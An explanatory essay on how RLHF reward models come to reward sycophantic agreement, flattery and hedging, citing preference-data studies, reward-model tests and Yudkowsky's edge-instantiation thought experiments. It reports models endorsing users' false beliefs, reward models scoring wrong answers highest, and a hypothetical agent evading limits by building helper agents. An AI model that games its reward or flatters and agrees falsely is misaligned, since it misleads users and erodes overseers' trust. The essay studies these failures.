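# Hedging, Flattery and Agreement as Exploits of Learned Reward Models

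## Learned rewards and the idea of edge instantiation

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with the user, praise the question, open a claim with "I'm not sure, but", and close with advice to consult a professional. Researchers often trace these habits to a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, developers adjust a language model so that its replies get high scores from a second model, the *reward model*, which was trained on human judgments to predict which replies people prefer.

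The score is only a stand-in for quality. If an unearned compliment raises the score but doesn't improve the reply, training still favors the compliment. Such a compliment is a *reward-model exploit*, a behavior that raises the learned score without improving what the designers wanted the score to measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, hypothesized that a system that maximizes almost any objective people give it will reach a solution that looks extreme and strange to them. He called this *edge instantiation*. Flattery and caveats also come from optimizing a score that imperfectly matches its purpose, but they hardly look strange, so it is unclear whether they are a mild case of edge instantiation or something else.

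### How people's choices become a score

The rules of a board game supply a score, but no comparable formula exists for a good poem or a good answer to a question about grief. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that a system could learn without such a formula. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of behavior from Atari games and simulated robots, and the system inferred from their choices what to aim for. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and it could learn a new and complex behavior from about an hour of a person's time.

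Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the case for learned rewards in language tasks with two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. No fact settles which poem is better the way a fact settles who is president. He adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which helps explain why comparisons work so well as training data.

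A rater typically sees a prompt with two replies and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie. Developers often keep only which reply won and discard the strength of the preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, three to five people judged each pair. Nvidia averaged the three scores that agreed most closely, rounded the result, and left out ties when training reward models. Records like these, called *preference data*, are relative. As Lambert points out, the winning reply only had to beat its rival, and both may be wrong.

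To turn wins and losses into a score, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs of a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$,

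$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is 0.31 when the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every reply would not change it.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Anything in the text that helps predict the raters' choices can earn points, whatever the raters' reasons were. Suppose many pairs of replies differ only in an opening compliment, and raters pick the reply with the compliment 55% of the time. The best fit then scores that reply ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the other. The *reward gap* of a feature is the average score of replies that have it minus the average score of replies that lack it. A positive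 gap does not establish an exploit, since a caveat may score well because it is correct.

### How the score changes the model

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training, the *policy*, here written π. It is a probability distribution over replies to a prompt: for any question, some answers are likely and others are not. Developers could simply push the policy toward the highest-scoring replies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before reward training. The objective becomes

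$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over replies that the policy produces, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A reply that has become ten times as likely as it used to be therefore contributes ln(10), or 2.3, and costs the policy 2.3β points whenever it comes up. The number β is the *KL penalty*: a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. In practice the score usually arrives once, at the end of the reply, while developers spread the penalty over the individual words and word fragments.

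The policy that exactly solves this objective is the reference model with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its score.

*Best-of-N* sampling uses the same score without training the policy. The model writes N replies to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies optimizes the score more strongly. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives an upper bound of log N − (N−1)/N on the divergence from the original model, which is about 1.8 for N = 16.

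The same paper points out that training with a KL penalty and picking the best of N both, ideally, only reweight what the starting model could already produce. This rules out few extreme outputs in principle, since a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, but it rules out many in practice. A reply that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will almost never appear among sixteen samples, however high it would have scored, while a stock compliment will appear often.

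Even with these restraints, training can lead to *over-optimization*. Lambert describes its usual course, in which the score keeps climbing while the quality of the replies rises for a time and then falls. His list of common signs in early chat models includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", uninformative answers full of repetition and hedging, over-apologizing, self-doubt and flattery of the user. He also gives an example of a different kind of failure, in which a model repeats rare words or fragments because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. He considers it an open question which errors in training cause the failures on his list.

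### Edge instantiation

The fullest statement of Yudkowsky's hypothesis is *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped found to explain AI alignment and mathematics. An advanced agent's utility function is the quantity it acts to maximize. The article predicts that, for most utility functions people "might try to formalize or teach", the maximum lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions, and the solution there is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. The word "teach" extends the claim to learned objectives, including reward models.

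Edge instantiation belongs to a family of related ideas. The broadest is *perverse instantiation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI doing what people asked in an unforeseen and destructive way. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and works directly on their facial muscles instead of making them happy. An *unforeseen maximum* is a narrower idea. It occurs when the designer sees that the best-scoring option they can think of is good, but overlooks a higher-scoring option that is not. Edge instantiation is narrower still because it includes the prediction that the overlooked option will tend to be extreme.

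The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value. Yudkowsky uses this observation to explain why an agent's solution would be extreme, and not merely different from what the designer imagined. An agent that maximizes only human safety, for example, will reduce human freedom to zero. On this account, ambiguity alone doesn't explain the problem, because an ambiguous instruction might lead an agent to pick an odd interpretation now and then, whereas a maximizer searches for odd interpretations whenever they score higher.

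He illustrates why the problem is hard to fix mainly with a version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron and has about four buckets of water in mind. If the utility function rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the workplace. The designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within the limit by building smaller agents, which build others and flood the workplace again. Next, the designer replaces the rising scale with a utility of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. A maximizer can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having helpers refill the cauldron again and again. Even an agent that accepts any good-enough outcome is not safe, because flooding the room also qualifies,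 and some step in the agent's reasoning may favor it for other reasons.

Yudkowsky calls the pattern in the first repair the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When the designer rules out one bad solution, the new maximum tends to be close to the old one and is usually just as extreme. He claims that the problem is real and important and that most simple repairs will fail, but not that it is insoluble.

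The hypothesis is about advanced agents, and Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much less severe in weaker systems. He also warns that in early systems it might appear in a harmless form that seems easy to patch. One possible solution he lists is *limited optimization*, in which an agent predictably stops short of extremes. A KL penalty looks like a crude version of this, because it keeps training from aiming to maximize the learned score alone. Chat models are therefore an imperfect test of the hypothesis, though they are real systems optimized for an objective that people taught by example.

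### Five features that are easy to confuse

Discussions of these habits often lump several together as "hedging" or "sycophancy". The table gives invented replies to a user who writes, "I think cracking my knuckles will give me arthritis. Am I right?"

| Feature | Invented reply | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No. Studies have found no link between knuckle cracking and arthritis." | Correct and direct |
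| Agreement | "Yes, you're right. Cracking your knuckles wears out the joints and leads to arthritis." | False |
| Flattery | "What a perceptive question! No, studies have found no link." | Correct, with unearned praise |
| Uncertainty marker | "I'm not sure, but I don't think knuckle cracking causes arthritis." | Correct, with less confidence |
| Disclaimer | "No, studies have found no link. This is not medical advice, so please see a doctor about any concerns." | Correct, with a safety statement |
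| Vagueness | "Many things affect the health of your joints, and habits can play a part." | Missing |

*Sycophancy* covers both agreement and flattery, and means agreeing with or validating users who need correction or qualification. The term can also have a broader meaning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that the company began to withdraw three days after release. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

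Agreement is easier to define exactly than hedging or flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares the user's claim, the model's answer and the true answer. It counts a reply as sycophantic agreement if the model repeats the user's false claim but gives the right answer when nobody has suggested a wrong one. Without the second condition, ignorance would count as sycophancy. If the claim is true, repeating it is genuine agreement. The paper counts exaggerated praise of the user separately, whether or not the answer is right. A model that calls the user brilliant and then accepts that 18 − 12 = 5 shows both faults.

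The separation also appears inside the models. For each behavior, the researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activations with and without the behavior, then added that difference to the activations as the model ran. Increasing sycophantic agreement in this way left the model's praise and genuine agreement almost unchanged, and increasing praise had little effect on either kind of agreement. Most of the tests used simple arithmetic and facts, but the behaviors were also separable in longer, unscripted conversations. Removing a model's sycophantic agreement may therefore leave its flattery in place.

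Praise is harder to judge, because some of it is deserved. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues treat flattery as praise beyond what is warranted. How much praise a user has earned depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but sounds odd said to an engineer. By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise, with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 30B in between. Rates also varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. Two experienced schoolteachers independently labelled replies, and they agreed only moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers. The overall rates therefore depend on whose standard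 one uses, though a difference as large as the one between moral reasoning and chemistry would probably remain under another.

The term "hedging" covers the other features in the table. An *uncertainty marker* lowers the stated confidence of a claim. It is a fault only when the model has good grounds for more confidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that a model can acknowledge uncertainty without endorsing a user's false premise. A *disclaimer* adds a statement about safety or liability without changing the claim's stated confidence. *Vagueness* can sound confident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines it as broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question instead of specific ones that answer it. Any of these can become *boilerplate*, stock wording that a model repeats whether or not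 the prompt calls for it.

Researchers do not always keep these categories separate. Bharadwaj and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with the user's opinions, but their example of a sycophantic reply consists largely of praise for an "insightful question", and the question is a neutral one about the benefits of exercise. A finding about "sycophancy" in such a study may be about flattery, or about a mixture of flattery and agreement.

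### Ordinary words, extreme solution?

The replies in the table are all familiar from customer service. Flooding a workshop with tiny helpers is plainly an extreme solution, but it is less clear how a caveat or a compliment could be one.

One reading is that the extreme is in the policy as a whole, not in any single reply. The learned score rewards replies that sound pleasing but leaves other properties unconstrained, such as whether the user deserved the praise or whether the caveat applies. Training then pushes those properties as far as the KL penalty allows. On this reading, the wording at this edge is familiar only because the optimizer is still weak and starts from human text.

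The competing interpretation is that training moves the policy toward typical replies. Raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text (*typicality bias*), and a safe reply seldom loses a comparison badly. A policy trained on such choices learns to overuse replies that few people would object to. On this view, its replies would lack variety and attention to the case at hand, but further optimization would not make them strange.

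If hedging, flattery and agreement are a mild form of edge instantiation, stronger optimization should push replies toward text that no person would write, and suppressing one habit should make a related one appear. If the model is instead converging on ordinary replies, stronger optimization should make replies more alike while each stays unremarkable, and correcting the preference in the data should largely remove the habit.

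## Why agreement and flattery score well

Both readings assume that agreement and flattery raise the learned score. This happens only if raters tend to choose agreeable replies and the reward model then rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Neither is guaranteed, since people also like accurate answers, and a user who is right deserves agreement.

### Early evidence from raters' choices

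In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five chat models from 2023 and found sycophancy in all of them. The models reviewed an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it and less favorably if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had used human feedback in training all five models, so the researchers looked for a cause in human preference data.

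They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value $\phi_i$ of +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted a formula that resembles the Bradley-Terry model but builds the score out of named features:

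$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ shifts the odds when the other 22 stay the same. Using only these features, the formula predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Even the strongest feature raised a reply's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, which is worth about 0.24 points of reward. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a reply win.

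A second experiment focused on users who are wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had one sycophantic reply, which argued that the user was right, and two truthful replies, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained the correction. The researchers used a reward model to pick the sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, which made it hard to beat.

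The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. Against the explained correction, the sycophantic reply usually lost, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers also compared each sycophantic reply with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

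The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it appears. The paper's example of a bare correction is "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and a rater who doesn't know the answer could reasonably prefer a reply that gives reasons. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and none of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so their errors seem to come more from failing to spot well-argued falsehoods than from wanting to hear agreement. Either would raise the scores of sycophantic replies.

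The Claude 2 reward model did not consistently favor agreement. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 itself, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased.

### Which agreement raters reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since separated deserved from undeserved agreement on a much larger scale. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. In the first, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote, usually on replies from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four replies.

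A language model graded all 41,783 sampled exchanges in which the user made a claim. It labelled the claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On test items, its judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers then compared chosen replies with rejected ones, splitting each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable, given in percentage points.

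| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If the replies differed in no other way, a reward model trained on either of the first two datasets would learn to score the more agreeable reply about 0.35 points higher, and one trained on the third about 0.1 higher.

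These averages combine users who were right with users who were wrong. The next table gives the same gap, in percentage points, for particular kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
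| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF favored agreement most when the user was right and only a little when the user made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, the gap between agreeing and disagreeing replies was largest for invalid moral claims, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the reply that pushed back. The two rows about the user's own actions or work come closest to flattery, but they measure validation rather than unearned praise, for which preference data offers less direct evidence.

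High stakes had no consistent effect either. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the gap roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general.

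### From a lean in the choices to a reward gap

A lean toward agreement among raters does not guarantee that agreeing replies get higher scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user expresses a false belief. Draw one reply $y_1$ that endorses the belief and one reply $y_0$ that corrects it, both from the reference model. This is a *mixed pair*. Now take the probability that a rater would choose the endorsement, convert it to log-odds, and average over all such pairs:

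$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

The result is the *mixed-pair bias statistic*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two scores, so the average log-odds is the reward gap for agreement on this prompt. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly therefore has a positive gap exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. Comparisons between two endorsing replies, or between two correcting ones, affect only the ranking within each group.

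Because $B(x)$ averages log-odds, a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for endorsement. Suppose the endorsing reply wins 60% of comparisons in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but is so bad in the tenth that it wins only 1%. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons overall, but $B(x)$ is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned score favors correction.

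Real choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also give a margin of safety. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The reward gap is then certain to be positive if

$$B(x) > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

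With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. An endorsing reply with a 56% chance of winning each mixed pair just exceeds the threshold. That is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, so a preference of realistic size can produce a reward gap, but only by a narrow margin.

The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user believes, not for one side of an argument. It can be positive both for a user who holds one mistaken view and for a user who holds the opposite one, so balancing a dataset between political camps, for example, would not remove the preference. When Shapira and colleagues scored replies with public reward models, replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake.

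They offer two explanations for why a rater would choose a false reply. The rater may find it kinder or more supportive of the user, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception, so the reply sounds true. Based on the second explanation, they conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies than when independent raters do, because prompt writers always share the user's beliefs.

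The results from Chatbot Arena fit the conjecture, since its voters write their own prompts and its gap on invalid moral claims is by far the largest of the three datasets. But the datasets also differ in their models, raters and instructions, and nobody has tested the conjecture by giving the same replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

### How people rate advice about themselves

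Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to test what people think of advice that takes their side (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

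Participants rated the sycophantic advice 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted its source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right in the conflict, and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently did not knowingly trade accuracy for comfort, and asking raters to reward honesty might not have changed their ratings much.

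The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may come from participants' dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as endorsements. Each participant also rated only the one kind of advice they received, whereas raters who produce preference data choose between replies shown side by side. A rater who sees both the flattering and the critical answer may notice what the flattering one left out.

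The results also don't show that the effect is stronger when people bring a real problem of their own. Agreement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats, and by 0.64 and 0.90 in the imagined dilemmas, but the formats differ too much for a fair test of the conjecture. Still, in all three experiments, raters were in the user's position and scored agreement higher.

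### How reward models score agreement

Raters' preferences affect training only through the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They first had each model score the possible answers and kept only the questions on which the correct answer scored highest, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and counted how often the scores favored it. Ideally, the scores would favor every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

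| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did worst when the user suggested a wrong answer, but much of its apparent sycophancy is probably instability, with any change to the prompt upsetting the ranking. Without a suggestion, it scored the right answer highest on every one of these questions, but when the user suggested that same answer, the rate fell to 60%. AllenAI-Llama-8B gives clearer evidence of sycophancy. It almost always kept the right answer on top when the user suggested it, but it scored the user's wrong answer highest more than half the time. Being good at judging replies in general does not prevent sycophancy.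 Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but still favored the user's wrong answer on 31% of the questions it got right without a suggestion.

Fein and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the reward models agree more than raters would. Bharadwaj and colleagues made that comparison using *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of a reply that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an ordinary reply to make it more sycophantic. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as the smoothness of the prose, the model then rewrote the sycophantic version to remove the sycophancy. The researchers compared the two rewrites, which share most of these side effects.

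Researchers used 100 prompts that express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. Three people judged each pair of replies, and the majority chose the sycophantic one about half the time. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as *LLM judges*, meaning general-purpose language models asked to pick the better of two replies. These chose the sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data chose it about as often as people did or, if anything, slightly less.

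The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but they differed from the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges who each chose the sycophantic version about half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on about 50% of pairs. The reward models had thus learned roughly how often people accept a sycophantic reply, but not much about when. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human votes, since each pair received only three.

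The high rate among LLM judges matters because developers also use such judges to supply the reward in training. These judges' instructions can unintentionally favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

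The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each rubric and, separately, against a rubric that rewarded the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained toward the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained toward their opposites. The difference is small, about three points, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily during training. The researchers had looked for values likely to cause trouble, and when they picked 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that agreement can earn reward even though no human rater chose it, but not how often this happens.

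### Agreement that came before the reward

A positive reward gap would explain why training keeps or strengthens a habit, but the habit may have started earlier. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested every copy for caving in to a user's objections, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image when giving advice.

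Most of the sycophancy was already present after *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before the models learned from any preference data. On each test, the models' sycophancy score at that stage was at least 92% of their score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 percentage points.

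Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models, which have learned only to continue text, rarely drop a correct answer when the user objects. Yang and colleagues, however, measured high rates of such reversals in base models. Some of the conflict may arise because base models often produce malformed replies in conversation. Both teams found these reversals in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

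These findings weaken the claim that preferences create sycophancy, but preferences may still contribute to it. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training text activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the replies that won comparisons activated it more than the replies that lost. Stronger chat models also wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Those models had already been through preference training, so the small models may have inherited its effects. The three families also learned directly from preference data, without a separate reward model, so they test the effects of a learned score only indirectly.

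Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. On that view, a reward model can be at fault for failing to remove sycophancy as well as for creating it.

Some agreement depends on what the prompt contains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Reward training may have taught models to respond to such cues, but the experiment does not show the source of this sensitivity.

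### A faulty copy or a faithful one?

A reward model may give a false but agreeable reply a high score because it wrongly predicts what raters would choose, or because it correctly predicts that they would choose the falsehood.

Shapira and colleagues favor the second account and describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modeling. Their proof partly supports this view by showing that a bias among raters ends up in the reward even with unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. A better reward model would not help, because it would copy the bias more exactly. The votes in Chatbot Arena and the ratings in the *Science* experiments suggest that such a bias exists, at least when people judge advice on moral and personal matters. Some of what these people reward may also have real value to them. In a comment on the *Science*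 study, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), a critic named Meng warned that reducing sycophancy could make AI systems seem less empathetic.

But the proof assumes that reward models learn without error, so it cannot show that real ones do. The comparison with human votes suggests that they make many errors. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophantic replies about as often as people did overall, but in many cases where people did not. HH-RLHF suggests how this could happen. Its raters rewarded agreement mostly when the user was right, and a reward model that cannot always tell whether the user is right may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good. It would then wrongly reward agreement with invalid claims, for which the raters showed little preference. This remains a conjecture, because the Meta researchers examined the raters' choices without training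 a reward model on them.

The evidence best fits a mixture of the two accounts. Raters mildly favor agreement in general and strongly favor it in some areas, such as moral disputes, and reward models extend this preference to cases where the raters would not have favored agreement. How much raters and reward models each contribute probably varies by dataset. For example, a reward model that favored agreement with invalid moral claims would accurately predict raters' preferences in Chatbot Arena but not in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored pushback on such claims.

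Whether false agreement is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted the score to measure. If they wanted accurate and useful answers, agreeing with a user's mistake is an exploit even if raters prefer it, because it raises the score and makes the answer worse. If they wanted only to predict what raters choose, false agreement is an exploit only where the reward model scores it higher than raters would.

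Edge instantiation can occur even without an error in learning. The agent that floods the workshop evaluates its utility function correctly, but the function rewards the wrong outcome. A perfectly learned measure of approval could therefore still give its highest score to an extreme policy, one that endorses everything its users believe. Whether the reward model has learned the raters' preferences accurately matters more for repair. More choices from the same raters could correct a model that has learned their preferences wrongly, but would only reinforce a preference that they really have.

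## When caveats earn reward and when they cost it

The public reward models that researchers have tested usually take points off for the most recognizable hedge, "I'm not sure, but". The evidence therefore supports the common account of hedging only for some kinds of caution and some kinds of reward. In that account, caveats make a reply harder to fault, raters reward replies they cannot fault, and training therefore adds caveats everywhere. The account resembles the one given for agreement, and Lambert lists hedging beside flattery as a symptom of over-optimization, which suggests a shared cause.

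### Two observations from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user, though the contractors also considered truthfulness and possible harm.

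The resulting model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and put the complete destruction of the pumpkin last among several possibilities. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may therefore have favored replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the pattern. The researchers did not test this explanation or count how often the model hedged, and they picked the pumpkin question because it illustrated the fault.

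Some hedged answers may also have been preferred because they were better than the alternative. The original GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in, and a noncommittal answer is better than that. A reward model trained on many such comparisons could learn to reward caution and keep doing so after the policy had stopped making wild claims.

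Another of their examples combines hedging with agreement. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, credited one to "some experts", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The caveats made the reply sound careful but did not correct the absurd premise.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with those of a language model, which read two replies and one of 16 written principles and picked the less harmful reply. They trained the reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. Policies trained too long against this reward could become overly harsh, or could add stock reassurance to most of their replies to "red-team" prompts, which are messages written to provoke harmful output. Asked whether white people are superior to other races,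 one such policy clearly said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

The reassurance in that reply is boilerplate, and it is closer to unearned praise than to hedging, because nothing in the reply lowers the stated confidence of a claim. It also suits the reward that produced it. Under one of the principles, the better reply was the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and a warm closing line fits that description whatever the question was.

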